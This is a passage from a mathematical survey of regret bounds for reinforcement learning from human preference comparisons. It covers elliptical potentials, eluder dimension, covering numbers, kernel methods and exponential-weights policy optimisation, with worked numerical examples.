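Mₖ = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₖ₋₁xₖ₋₁ᵀ

collect the earlier ones. The uncertainty of the new comparison is uₖ = ‖xₖ‖_{Mₖ⁻¹}. If every xₖ has length at most L and λ ≥ L², the lemma states that

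Σₖ uₖ² ≤ 2d log(1 + KL²/(λd)).

The proof tracks the determinant of Mₖ. Each comparison multiplies it by exactly 1 + uₖ², so a surprising comparison makes it grow a lot. But the sum of the eigenvalues rises by at most L² per episode, so after K episodes the determinant is at most (λ + KL²/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives

Σₖ log(1 + uₖ²) ≤ d log(1 + KL²/(λd)),

and the lemma follows because u² ≤ 2 log(1 + u²) whenever u is at most 1.

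By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the uncertainties themselves is at most √(2dK log(1 + KL²/(λd))). With one feature, the uncertainty after k identical comparisons is about 1/√k, so the sum over K episodes is about 2√K. With d = 10 and λ = L² = 1, the bound is about 1,180 over 10,000 episodes, or an average of 0.12 per episode. Over a million episodes, the bound on the average falls to 0.015.

To get regret, one multiplies by the parameter error. Measured with Mₖ, which is a sum and not an average, this error is of order κ√(d log K). The extra logarithm is there because the bound must hold in all episodes at once, with comparisons that depend on earlier answers. If the loss in each episode is at most a constant times this error times uₖ, then

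Regret(K) ≤ Õ(κ√d × √(dK)) = Õ(κd√K).

One factor of √d comes from estimating d weights and the other from having d directions to explore.

The argument works only if uₖ is the uncertainty of the pair that the person actually compares. VPO violates this condition in Li and Yan's counterexample, where it keeps comparing the two bad responses.

### The first finite-time bounds for trajectory preferences

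Pacchiano and colleagues satisfy this condition through how they choose the two policies. When the transitions are known, their algorithm keeps as candidates the policies that no other policy clearly beats, given the current confidence radius. It plays the two candidates whose expected features differ most in uncertain directions.

With high probability, π⋆ is also a candidate. The value of any candidate π is then below that of π⋆ by at most twice the confidence radius times the uncertainty of the pair (π, π⋆). Since the algorithm plays the most uncertain pair of candidates, this bound also holds with the uncertainty of the pair played, and the elliptical potential lemma can be used to bound the total loss over all rounds.

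The person compares two sampled trajectories, but regret depends on the policies' expected features. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the matrix of expected feature differences is at most twice the matrix of observed ones plus a correction, which adds a term of order LW√d to the confidence radius. Here L now limits the length of a trajectory's feature vector. The regret is then of order (κ + LW)d√K up to logarithms and does not depend on the number of states or actions. (The factor S in the bound in their abstract looks like an old symbol for the weight limit W.) They consider d√K growth nearly optimal because, even with numerical rewards, linear bandits have a lower bound of Ω(d√K).

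When the transitions are unknown, the algorithm must also estimate how often each policy reaches each state. It adds a bonus for rarely visited state–action pairs, both when it decides which policies remain candidates and when it picks the pair to play. With S states and A actions, the theorem in the paper's main text gives

Õ(κd√K + H²√(SAdK) + H^(3/2) S√(AdK)),

which differs from the expression in the abstract. Take κ = 5, d = 20, H = 10, S = 1,000 and A = 10, and set the omitted factors to one. The preference term is then 100√K, while the two transition terms add up to about 490,000√K. In a problem like this, nearly all of the guaranteed loss comes from not knowing the environment. This cost does not arise for language models.

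### Randomised exploration

These bounds apply to the number of episodes and do not cover computing time. The candidate set can contain exponentially many policies even in a problem with few states. Finding the most uncertain pair is also difficult because standard planning methods rely on sums of per-step rewards, and the uncertainty of a whole trajectory is not such a sum.

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, replace both steps with random noise. They assume that transitions and rewards are both linear in d known features. In each episode, their algorithm fits θ̂ to the comparisons so far, then draws weights from a normal distribution centred on θ̂, with more variance in directions the comparisons cover less. The random weights still give every step its own reward, so ordinary dynamic programming can compute a policy for them. The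 algorithm adds similar noise to its value estimates to explore the transitions, and it caps these estimates where data are sparse. The noise makes the estimate optimistic with constant probability, which is enough for the proof.

Each episode compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the policy introduced in the previous episode. Each policy is therefore used in two consecutive episodes, so the total regret is about twice the regret of the new policies alone. Wu and Sun argue that this also works better in practice than drawing both trajectories from the current policy, which produces nearly identical pairs once the policy becomes almost deterministic.

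The algorithm asks the person only when the answer is uncertain enough. It draws two sets of weights from its distribution and computes how much they disagree, on average, about the difference in returns between the two trajectories. If the expected disagreement is below a threshold ε, it skips the question. With trajectory features scaled to length at most 1, the bounds are

- regret: Õ(ε√d K + d³H^(5/2)√((κ + W²)K)), plus a term that does not grow with K,
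- questions: Õ(d⁴(κ + W²)²/ε²).

Their regret adds the losses of the two policies, so it is twice the averaged regret.

A lower threshold ε means less regret but more questions. If ε = K^(−a) for some a up to 1/2, regret grows as K^(1−a) and the number of questions as K^(2a). For a million episodes and a = 1/2, these powers are 1,000 for regret and a million for questions, so the person answers in every episode. For a = 1/4, they are about 32,000 for regret and 1,000 for questions. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues for the simpler bandit setting, which shows that no algorithm can improve how this trade-off depends on K.

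The other factors are far from optimal. The main term grows as d³, whereas it grows as d in the bound from Pacchiano and colleagues. The term that does not grow with K contains d^(17/2), which is about 316 million for d = 10.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the dependence on d. They assume access to a reinforcement learning method that finds a near-optimal policy for any given reward, and use it as a subroutine. Their algorithm also perturbs the estimated weights and compares each new policy with the previous one. Its averaged regret is Õ(√(κd³K)), so for d = 10 the dependence on d contributes a factor of about 32, compared with 1,000 for d³. The bound is still √d times larger than those of the intractable methods, because the noise added to the weights has to be √d times wider than the confidence set. In each episode, they run the subroutine until its policy is within 1/√K of optimal,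 so policy-optimisation error adds at most √K to the total regret.

### Collecting trajectories before asking for labels

In the linear model, the data matrix depends on which trajectories the person compares but not on their answers. A learner can therefore plan an informative set of comparisons before it has a single label. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build an algorithm, REGIME, on this idea:

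1. It explores the environment without any reward until it has an accurate model of the transitions.
2. Using this model, it repeatedly finds the two policies whose feature difference is most uncertain and adds that difference to the data matrix, as if the comparison had already taken place.
3. It runs all the chosen pairs and only then asks people for labels.
4. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for it.

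If we ignore the horizon, norm bounds and logarithms, REGIME needs about κ²d²/ε² labels to produce a final policy with suboptimality at most ε. Zhan and colleagues calculate that the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε², because it requires a label for every pair of trajectories. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, REGIME needs 10,000/ε² labels and the other algorithm needs about 200 million/ε². Both need a similar order of magnitude of trajectories, but REGIME learns the transitions without human labels.

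People can also label all the pairs in parallel, and the same trajectories can be used to learn other rewards that are linear in the same features. Step 2 is still hard to compute, since it is the maximisation that Wu and Sun wanted to avoid. Zhan and colleagues suggest using gradient ascent for it.

REGIME guarantees a policy with small suboptimality, but it doesn't guarantee small regret because it ignores reward while it explores. If a learner explores for about 1/ε² episodes and then plays the resulting policy, its regret over K episodes is of order 1/ε² + εK. Choosing ε = K^(−1/3) minimizes this order, giving K^(2/3). This regret is worse than √K, but the learner needs only about K^(2/3) labels, the fewest that Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound allows for this much regret.

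### Beyond linear rewards

Developers usually train the whole network, not just its last layer, so the reward is not linear in its parameters. The second-derivative matrix of ℓ then has an additional term, the average over comparisons of the noise times the second derivatives of the predicted difference in returns. Zhu and colleagues bound this term by a constant in their non-linear extension, so their error bound does not go to zero even with unlimited data. Other analyses avoid the constant by limiting the complexity of the reward class.

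Chen, Chen and colleagues need neither the constant nor a limit on the complexity of the class. In their proof, the noise has mean zero at the true parameters, so the additional part shrinks like 1/√n. Near the true parameters, it can change only in proportion to the distance from them. The error therefore satisfies a quadratic inequality whose solution is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where d is now the number of parameters. The bound still includes the factor κ.

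The gain is small in the linear case. The earlier bound does not vanish for a fixed λ > 0, but Zhu and colleagues already allow λ = 0 when the data cover every direction.

This result requires that the true parameters belong to the class, that the second derivatives change smoothly, and that the parameter range not be too large. Most importantly, the data must cover every direction in parameter space, which means the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix must be positive. The data matrix here uses the gradient of the predicted difference in returns in place of xᵢ. A matrix built from n comparisons has rank at most n, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero when there are fewer comparisons than parameters. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a reward model with billions of trained parameters and, say, 100,000 comparisons.

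A second version of the bound uses the learned parameters instead of the unknown true ones, so the learner can compute the matrix and choose new comparisons that raise its smallest eigenvalue. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a reward network of 84 parameters and 100 initial comparisons. The reward model predicted 73% of preferences correctly at first. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen by their method raised it to 96%.

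## How do the size of the model class and the confidence level enter?

The bounds for linear rewards measure the size of the class by its number of weights, d. Counting parameters works badly for large networks and doesn't work at all for classes of smooth functions with no fixed list of parameters. A more general measure of size is the number of reward models in the class that differ noticeably from one another.

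### A finite list of candidates

Suppose the learner has a list of N reward models, one of which is true, and picks the model that makes the n observed answers most probable. It picks a wrong model only if that model makes the answers at least as probable as the true model does.

To see how unlikely this is, let p be the true probability of an answer to comparison i, and q its probability under a wrong candidate. Define

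hᵢ² = 1 − Σ √(pq), summed over the two possible answers.

This quantity, the squared Hellinger distance, is zero if the candidate predicts comparison i correctly and grows as the two predictions differ more. The expected value of √(q/p) is Σ p√(q/p) = 1 − hᵢ². Over n independent answers, the expected square root of the likelihood ratio is therefore at most exp(−nh²), where h² is the average of the hᵢ². The learner can pick the candidate only if the ratio is at least 1, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most exp(−nh²).

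If h² is above log(N/δ)/n, the probability is below δ/N. The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Since there are fewer than N wrong candidates, the learner avoids all those with h² above log(N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in a predicted preference probability is at most √2 hᵢ, so the root-mean-square error of the chosen model's predictions is at most

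√(2 log(N/δ)/n).

Multiplying by κ gives a bound on the error in the predicted differences in returns.

With 10,000 comparisons, N = 1,000 candidates and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the bound on the error in the predicted probabilities is 0.045. With a million candidates it is 0.058, only 30% higher. The bound depends on N and δ only through N/δ, so dividing δ by ten raises it as much as multiplying N by ten.

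### From a list to a covering number

An infinite class has no finite size N, but many of its members are almost identical. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of one of them everywhere. It is unrelated to the coverage of a dataset. Applying the union bound to these functions instead of the whole class adds an error of order ε, which is negligible for ε = 1/n, so the covering number replaces N in the bound.

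For a linear class, let the feature differences have length at most L and the weight vectors length at most W. Moving the weights by a distance of ε/L changes no predicted difference in returns by more than ε. It is therefore enough to cover the ball of possible weights with smaller balls of radius ε/L, which takes at most (1 + 2LW/ε)^d of them. The log-covering number is then at most

d log(1 + 2LW/ε),

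which is of order d up to a logarithm. With LW = 1 and ε = 1/10,000, it is about 9.9d. The direct analysis of logistic regression has d in the same place, so the covering argument loses a factor of about three in the error here. In return, it applies to classes with no linear structure.

### Why online learning needs a second measure

Suppose one of 1,000 responses has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The class contains 1,000 reward models, one for each response that could be the good one, and the log of its size is only 6.9. A learner can predict the reward of a randomly drawn response with 99.9% accuracy by always answering 0, but to find the good response it must try about 500 on average, even if it sees each reward without noise. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), a paper on bandits, uses a similar example in which regret grows in proportion to the number of candidates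 rather than its logarithm.

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduced a measure of how often a class can surprise a learner in this way. A new comparison is independent of earlier ones at scale ε if two models in the class differ by more than ε on it, even though the squared differences between their predictions on the earlier ones add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every comparison is independent of those before it, at some common scale of at least ε. In the example with observed rewards, each untried response is independent of the tried ones as long as at least two candidates remain, so the eluder dimension is 999. For a linear class it is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor.

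A counting argument connects this dimension to regret. Suppose the learner keeps every model whose squared distance from the best fit, summed over past comparisons, is at most ρ. Any two of these models have a total squared difference of at most 4ρ. Call a comparison surprising if two remaining models differ on it by more than ε. If a surprising comparison depends on several separate groups of earlier comparisons, the two models' squared difference exceeds ε² on each group, so there are fewer than 4ρ/ε² such groups. But a long run of surprising comparisons must include one that depends on many groups, since no independent sequence is longer than the eluder dimension d_E. At most (4ρ/ε² + 1)d_E comparisons can therefore be surprising.

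Adding up the uncertainty over all scales gives a total of order √(d_E ρK). For a finite class with numerical feedback, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) sets ρ = 8 log(N/δ), so regret is of order

√(d_E × log(N/δ) × K).

The logarithm measures how hard the model is to estimate, and d_E measures how long exploration can take. In a linear class, both are of order d, which gives the familiar d√K regret bound.

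The log-covering number and the eluder dimension can differ greatly for neural networks. A single neuron with a ReLU activation outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. Its log-covering number is of order d, but its eluder dimension can be exponential in d because the neuron can be positive in only one narrow region. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) attributes this to the flat part of the activation, and shows that the dimension doesn't grow exponentially if the slope is bounded away from zero. Since the eluder dimension gives only an upper bound on regret, a large value doesn't prove that every algorithm has large regret.

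### Regret bounds for general classes

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, proved the first regret bound of this form for trajectory preferences. Their algorithm, PbOP, fits the preference probability directly by least squares, without assuming a particular link function. Like the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, it keeps the policies that no other policy clearly beats and plays the most uncertain pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is

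Õ(√(d_T K log(N_T/δ)) + √(d_P HK log(N_P/δ))),

where d_T and N_T are the eluder dimension and covering number of the class of preference functions, and d_P and N_P are those of the class of transition models.

If both classes are linear, with D_T and D_P features, the bound becomes Õ(D_T√K + D_P√(HK)). Chen, Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound of Ω(D_T√K + D_P√K), so the dependence on the number of features is unavoidable in the linear case. They suspect the remaining gap of a factor of √H comes from a loose upper bound. The algorithm searches over all policies, including those that depend on the whole history, so it isn't practical to run.

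This regret measures how often the best policy would win against the policies played, minus one half, so it does not depend explicitly on the size of the reward. For logistic preferences, however, the bound on the eluder dimension d_T contains the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest slopes of the link function. That ratio is κ/4, so the regret bound still depends on κ. With κ = 150, the squared ratio is about 1,400.

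Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that this is partly a defect of the measure. They study learners that observe numerical costs, and prove that the eluder dimension of some logistic classes grows exponentially with the range of the parameters, although the covering number does not depend on κ. The exponent in their proof is divided by 4,300, so the result does not show that the dimension is large at ordinary ranges. They instead measure the dimension only among models close to the true one. For logistic models this local dimension is of order d, up to logarithms, and the exponential factor moves to a part of the regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

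Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, replace the search over policies with posterior sampling. In each episode, their algorithm draws an action-value function at random, in proportion to how plausible it is given the comparisons so far. It then plays the best policy for that function and compares the result with a trajectory from the previous episode's policy. Their bound is of order

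κH√(d_B K log(HN/δ)).

Here d_B is the Bellman eluder dimension, which applies the same idea to the difference between the estimated value at one step and the reward plus the estimated value at the next. N is a bracketing number, which is similar to a covering number but counts the pairs of functions needed to enclose the class from below and above.

This result has three limitations. The regret is an average over a known prior on the true model, so it can be large on problems that the prior makes unlikely. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but κ is never below 4 there and is about 150 when H = 5. Finally, their analysis has to enlarge the model class to include averages over every posterior the learner might reach. K comparisons have 2^K possible outcomes, so a finite class can grow until its log size is of order K, which makes the bound linear in K. Linear classes avoid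 this problem because they remain linear when enlarged this way.

### Classes that grow with the number of episodes

In the kernel setting of Pavlovic and colleagues, the effective size of the class depends on K. A kernel measures how similar two state–action pairs are and implicitly defines an infinite list of features. Each feature has an eigenvalue that limits how much it can contribute, and the jth eigenvalue is at most a constant times j^(−b). A larger decay rate b means smoother functions. For Matérn kernels, the family they focus on, b = 2ν/m + 1, where ν is the smoothness and m is the number of inputs that describe a state–action pair.

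Their algorithm, PROSTO, repeats four steps in each episode:

1. It fits a reward to the earlier comparisons by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
2. It makes two copies of this estimate and adds a random function to each. The random functions vary most where the comparisons carry little information.
3. Working backwards from the last step, it computes action values for each copy. These combine the perturbed reward, an estimate of the next state's value and a bonus for poorly explored transitions.
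4. It runs the best policy for each copy from the same starting state, and the person compares the two trajectories.

The noise in step 2 replaces an exploration bonus for the whole trajectory, which the algorithm can't compute before it knows which states it will visit. The regret is, with high probability, at most

Õ(κ × max(H^2.5 K^(1 − (b−1)²/(2b(b+1))), H³ K^(1 − (b−1)/(2(b+1))))).

The first term has the higher power of K, so it eventually dominates. But for b = 2, the H³ term is larger until K passes about H⁶, which is a million episodes for H = 10. The table gives the powers of K for several decay rates, along with the growth of the log-covering number under Pavlovic and colleagues' tuning.

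| Decay rate b | Power of K, H^2.5 term | Power of K, H³ term | Log-covering number grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.999 | 0.99 | K^0.98 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | K^0.67 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | K^0.40 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.59 | K^0.18 |

The last column shows why the rates are slower than √K. Approximating every function in the class within ε takes about ε^(−2/(b−1)) features. For b = 2, halving ε quadruples the number of features, whereas in a linear class it stays at d. The approximation error adds about ε√K to the width of the confidence set, so the learner needs a finer cover as K grows, and a finer cover contains many more functions. For b = 2, going from 10,000 to a million episodes multiplies the log-covering number by about 22. In a linear class with ε = 1/K, it rises by about half.

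Exploration also becomes harder. *UBP2* (2026), which plans with preferences in a similar setting, measures how much the learner can still learn from the data using information gain, which plays the role of the determinant in the elliptical potential lemma. Information gain grows like d log K for a linear kernel and like K^(1/b), up to logarithms, for a Matérn kernel.

Pavlovic and colleagues control both effects mainly by strongly penalizing large weights, which keeps the estimates in a smaller class but adds some bias. The random functions cause a further difficulty because they are rougher than any function in the class. They prove that each random function is, with high probability, within ε of a function in a moderately enlarged class, so a cover still exists.

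The result matters mainly because it proves that sublinear regret is possible for all Matérn kernels, with computing time polynomial in K. The numerical guarantee is weak. Regret can never exceed HK, and with the omitted factors set to one, the bound for b = 2 and H = 1 falls below HK only after about 300 million episodes. For b = 4, this takes about 1,400 episodes. For H = 10, κ is about 22,000, and the bound for b = 2 takes around 10^70 episodes to fall below HK. The bound is weaker still for high-dimensional inputs, because b is only 1.05 when ν = 2.5 and the input has 100 dimensions. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible. The known route to optimal rates with numerical feedback divides the state space into small regions, which doesn't work when feedback covers a whole trajectory.

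### What a smaller δ costs

The confidence level affects the bound much less than the size of the class does. In the linear bound, δ enters through √(d + log(1/δ)). With d = 100, this factor is 10.15 for δ = 0.05 and 10.45 for δ = 0.0001, so a failure probability 500 times smaller widens the bound by 3%. With a single feature (d = 1), the same change widens it by 60%, because the estimation error term d no longer dominates log(1/δ).

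Online bounds have an extra log K because a union bound over the K episodes replaces δ with δ/K. This is why K appears next to the covering number in Chen, Zhong and colleagues' confidence radius.

Because the bound depends on δ only through a logarithm, converting it from a high-probability bound to a bound on expected regret loosens it only slightly. Suppose regret is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. In the remaining cases it is at most HK, since no episode can lose more than H. Expected regret is therefore at most C + δHK, and setting δ = 1/K gives C + H. This choice of δ also increases C slightly, because C now contains log K. With d = 100 and a million episodes, the factor √(d + log K) is 10.67, about 5% more than for δ = 0.05. Feng and Fu derive their expected bound in the same way. The reverse conversion loosens the bound far more, since Markov's inequality multiplies an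 expected bound by 1/δ, or 20 for δ = 0.05.

All of these probabilities assume that the class contains the true function, an assumption called realisability. δ measures only the risk of an unlucky sample, not the risk that this assumption is false. The union bound for the finite list relied on realisability in its first step, which compared each wrong candidate with a true one. Bakhtiari and colleagues relax the usual conditions by allowing noise that doesn't follow the assumed model, but they still require the average cost of each action to belong to the class.

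Suppose response A has a return 1 higher than response B. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. If B's confident tone sways them and they choose A only 40% of the time, a 99.99% confidence interval for that rate after 10,000 comparisons runs from about 38% to 42%. The learner concludes that B is better by about 0.4. Lowering δ to one in a billion only widens the interval to about 37%–43%. A larger class of reward models wouldn't help either, because the comparisons favour B. Under the win-probability regret of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, B would count as the better response, so their guarantee could hold while the learner loses true reward in every episode.

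## How does the step size control policy error?

Even with a perfect reward model, the learner still has to find a policy that scores well under it. Suppose for now that the estimated reward stays fixed and that the learner can compute exactly what each action is worth under it. The learner starts from a policy that gives all A actions equal probability and updates it after every episode. Its policy error over K episodes is

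Σₖ [V̂(π⋆) − V̂(πₖ)],

which is the middle term of the regret identity, summed over episodes.

### One learning problem per state

Let Q̂ₖ(s, a) be the action value, meaning the estimated return from the current step onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows πₖ. The performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, expresses the gap between two policies through these values:

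V̂(π⋆) − V̂(πₖ) = Σₕ E[Σₐ (π⋆(a|s) − πₖ(a|s)) Q̂ₖ(s, a)], summed over steps h = 1, …, H.

The expectation is over the state s that π⋆ reaches at step h. The proof of the lemma uses a policy that follows π⋆ for the first h steps and πₖ for the rest. Raising h from 0 to H turns this policy from πₖ into π⋆, and each time h increases by 1, the value changes by one term of the sum.

Suppose an episode has two steps. The current policy goes left and then earns 0.5. If it went right, it would then pick an action worth 0. The best policy goes right and picks an action worth 1, so the gap between the two policies is 0.5. In the lemma, the first step contributes 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, because going right is worse than going left if the current policy acts afterwards. The second step contributes 1 − 0 = 1, and the two add up to the gap of 0.5.

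The states in the lemma come from π⋆, which is the same in every episode, so one can sum over episodes separately in each state. Each state then has its own online learning problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses action probabilities, sees the action values, and tries to do almost as well as the best fixed choice. A bound that holds in every state also holds for any average over states, so the learner doesn't need to know how often π⋆ visits each state.

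### The exponential-weights bound

The standard method for such problems is exponential weights, also called mirror descent with a KL regulariser. It multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) = πₖ(a|s) exp(ηQ̂ₖ(s, a)) / Zₖ(s),

where Zₖ(s) is the rescaling factor. If two actions have values 3 and 2 and η = 0.1, one update moves the better action from 50% to 52.5%, and 50 updates move it to 99.3%. Adding a constant to every value in a state changes nothing, so the constant that comparisons cannot reveal does no harm here. The scale of the reward does matter, because doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling η.

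The same update maximises the expected action value minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the previous policy. This form resembles proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers have used to train language models, and Zhong and Zhang (2023) analyse it as a version of PPO in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*. Unlike a penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy, this one applies to each move separately, so it doesn't stop the policy from ending up far from where it started. Some papers write the update as exp(Q̂/η), so in their notation a larger η means a smaller move.

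To bound the error in one state, drop s from the notation and let Dₖ be the KL divergence of π⋆ from πₖ. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over actions drawn from π⋆ gives

η Σₐ π⋆(a)Q̂ₖ(a) = Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ + log Zₖ.

Since the action values lie between 0 and H, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, yields

log Zₖ ≤ η Σₐ πₖ(a)Q̂ₖ(a) + η²H²/8.

Combining the two and dividing by η, we get

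Σₐ [π⋆(a) − πₖ(a)] Q̂ₖ(a) ≤ (Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁)/η + ηH²/8.

Over K episodes the divergences cancel except for the first and the last. The last is never negative, and the first is at most log A because the initial policy is uniform. The error in one state is therefore at most log A/η + ηKH²/8. Summing over the H steps of the lemma gives

policy error ≤ H log A/η + ηKH³/8.

The proof never uses the fact that π⋆ is the best policy for the true reward. The bound therefore also holds against the best policy for the estimated reward, so it covers the policy-optimisation error too.

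### Choosing η

The first term is the error from adapting slowly. With a small η, the policy stays close to uniform for many episodes even if one action is clearly better. The second term is the error from changing the policy too much in response to each new set of values.

Overreaction causes loss when, for example, a state has two actions whose values alternate between H and 0. The first action is better in odd episodes and the second in even ones, so always playing the same action earns H/2 per episode on average. Exponential weights gives the actions equal probabilities in odd episodes but favours the first in even episodes, when it is worth nothing. For small η, the average loss is about ηH²/8 per episode, which matches the second term. With a very large η, the learner loses H/4 per episode however long it plays.

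The two terms are equal when η = (1/H)√(8 log A/K), and the bound is then

H²√(K log A/2).

For H = 10, A = 4 and K = 10,000, the best step size η is about 0.0033. The table shows the effect of other step sizes.

| Step size η | Slow adaptation | Overreaction | Bound on policy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00033 | 41,600 | 400 | 42,000 |
| 0.0017 | 8,300 | 2,100 | 10,400 |
| 0.0033 | 4,150 | 4,150 | 8,300 |
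| 0.0067 | 2,100 | 8,300 | 10,400 |
| 0.033 | 400 | 41,600 | 42,000 |

A step size that differs from the best one by a factor of two raises the bound by only 25%, while a factor of ten raises it about fivefold. Even at the best step size, the bound is 8,300, which allows an average loss of 0.83 per episode out of a maximum return of 10. Zhong and Zhang use a slightly looser inequality than Hoeffding's, which doubles the bound at the best step size.

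When the reward is fixed and the action values are exact, the bound overstates the harm from large steps. Each update shifts probability towards actions with higher values, so by the performance-difference lemma the new policy is at least as good as the old one, whatever the step size. The values therefore cannot oscillate and add regret as they do in the alternating example. A small η is mainly useful when the estimates change between updates.

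The bound depends on the number of actions, A, only through log A, but even log A can be large when each possible response of a language model counts as one action. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) keeps the initial divergence D₁ in the bound instead of replacing it with log A. If the best response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the initial policy, D₁ is only 6.9, no matter how many other responses exist. A good starting model therefore lowers the bound on policy error.

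### When the reward estimate changes between updates

In practice the learner refits its reward model as comparisons arrive, so Q̂ₖ is computed from a different reward in each episode. The exponential-weights bound still holds because its proof uses only the range of the values. *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2023) emphasizes that guarantees of this kind hold for any sequence of rewards, including one that an adversary chooses.

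*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses this freedom. Its algorithm, APPO, learns from a fixed dataset. Before every policy update, it refits the action values to make the current policy look as poor as possible compared with the policy that collected the data, while penalising disagreement with the reward model fitted to the comparisons. This makes the learner pessimistic without an explicit confidence set. Although APPO chooses these values adversarially, the average policy error after T updates is still of order RH√(log A/T), where R is the largest possible return.

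However, more updates require more data. To halve its guaranteed suboptimality, APPO needs four times as many updates and labelled comparisons, and 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories. Zhong and Zhang face a similar difficulty because their policy depends on the sum of all earlier action-value estimates, so the class of policies their proof must cover grows with every update. They address this by keeping each policy fixed for several episodes.

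The policy bound measures error against the values that the learner used, which may be wrong. Zhong and Zhang therefore split regret into the policy term and a separate charge for errors in Q̂. Define the Bellman error

eₖ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V̂ₖ(next state)] − Q̂ₖ(s, a),

where V̂ₖ(next state) is the learner's estimate of the remaining return. The total regret is the policy term plus

Σₖ Σₕ (E[eₖ under π⋆] − E[eₖ under πₖ]).

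If the learner knows the transitions and computes the action values exactly for its current reward model r̂ₖ, the Bellman error is r − r̂ₖ. The extra sum then equals terms (i) and (iii) of the regret identity. If the learner also estimates the transitions or samples its action values, the resulting errors add to the Bellman error.

In the earlier three-response example, exponential weights moves nearly all probability to response B, which the reward model wrongly ranks first. The policy term then becomes −0.2 per episode, and the separate charge becomes 0.4. A smaller step size η delays this loss but doesn't prevent it, because the error is in the reward model.

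### Adversarial preferences

The learner's task is harder if people's preferences change. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) lets preferences change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, although the whole sequence must be fixed in advance. The learner compares pairs of options rather than whole trajectories. At every state it visits, it shows the person two of M options, sees which one they prefer, and moves to a state that may depend on the pair. The paper's example is a recommendation page, where the items on display affect what the user looks for next.

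This setting does not assume an underlying reward, since preferences may be cyclic. Each option's score is its Borda score, the probability that it beats a randomly chosen opponent. The loss from showing a pair is one minus the average score of its two options. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

Their policy-optimisation algorithm runs exponential weights over pairs in each state, with known transitions. It must estimate the losses from a single trajectory per episode, which it does as follows:

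1. At each visited state, with a small probability γ, it shows a uniformly random pair. Otherwise it draws a pair from its current distribution.
2. It uses only the random comparisons to estimate losses. If the first option of a random pair loses, the algorithm assigns a loss of M/(2γ) to that option each time it appears in a pair. All other estimates are zero. One comparison thus gives unbiased estimates for every pair in that state.
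3. To estimate an action value, it adds the immediate loss to the estimated losses at later states on the trajectory. It can estimate the immediate loss of any pair after any visit to the state, but it can estimate later losses only for the pair it actually showed. It divides by the probability of reaching the state and showing the pair, plus a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero.
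4. It subtracts a bonus that makes pairs leading to rarely visited states more attractive, then updates the probabilities. The sign in the exponent is negative because these are losses.

The learner needs the bonus because the performance-difference lemma weights errors by how often the best policy visits each state. The best policy may often visit states that the learner rarely visits, where the learner's estimates are noisiest.

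Random comparisons increase regret but provide information about losses, and the learner needs a smaller step size because the resulting loss estimates are noisy. With M = 5 and γ = 0.1, a single lost comparison produces a loss estimate of 25 for a pair whose true loss is at most 1. Lowering γ makes such estimates rarer and larger. As a function of K, the regret bound contains terms of order γK for exploring, 1/η for adapting slowly, and ηK/γ for reacting to noise. These terms balance when γ is of order K^(−1/3) and η is of order K^(−2/3), which makes each term of order K^(2/3). For a million episodes, the factor K^(−2/3) is 0.0001, compared with 0.001 for the factor K^(−1/2) that applies with exact action values.

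With S states, Tsuchiya and colleagues prove a regret bound of

Õ((H⁴SM³)^(1/3) K^(2/3)),

plus terms of order √K. If the transitions are unknown, a modified version of the algorithm adds only further lower-order terms. Their second algorithm optimises over all states at once and has regret Õ((H³SM)^(1/3) K^(2/3)), which matches their lower bound up to logarithms. For H = 10, S = 100 and M = 10, with omitted factors set to one, the leading term of the policy-optimisation bound falls below the trivial bound HK only after a million episodes, whereas the other algorithm needs 1,000. In return, the policy-optimisation algorithm has simple closed-form updates, while the other must solve a convex optimisation problem in every episode. In small experiments, policy optimisation took less computing time.

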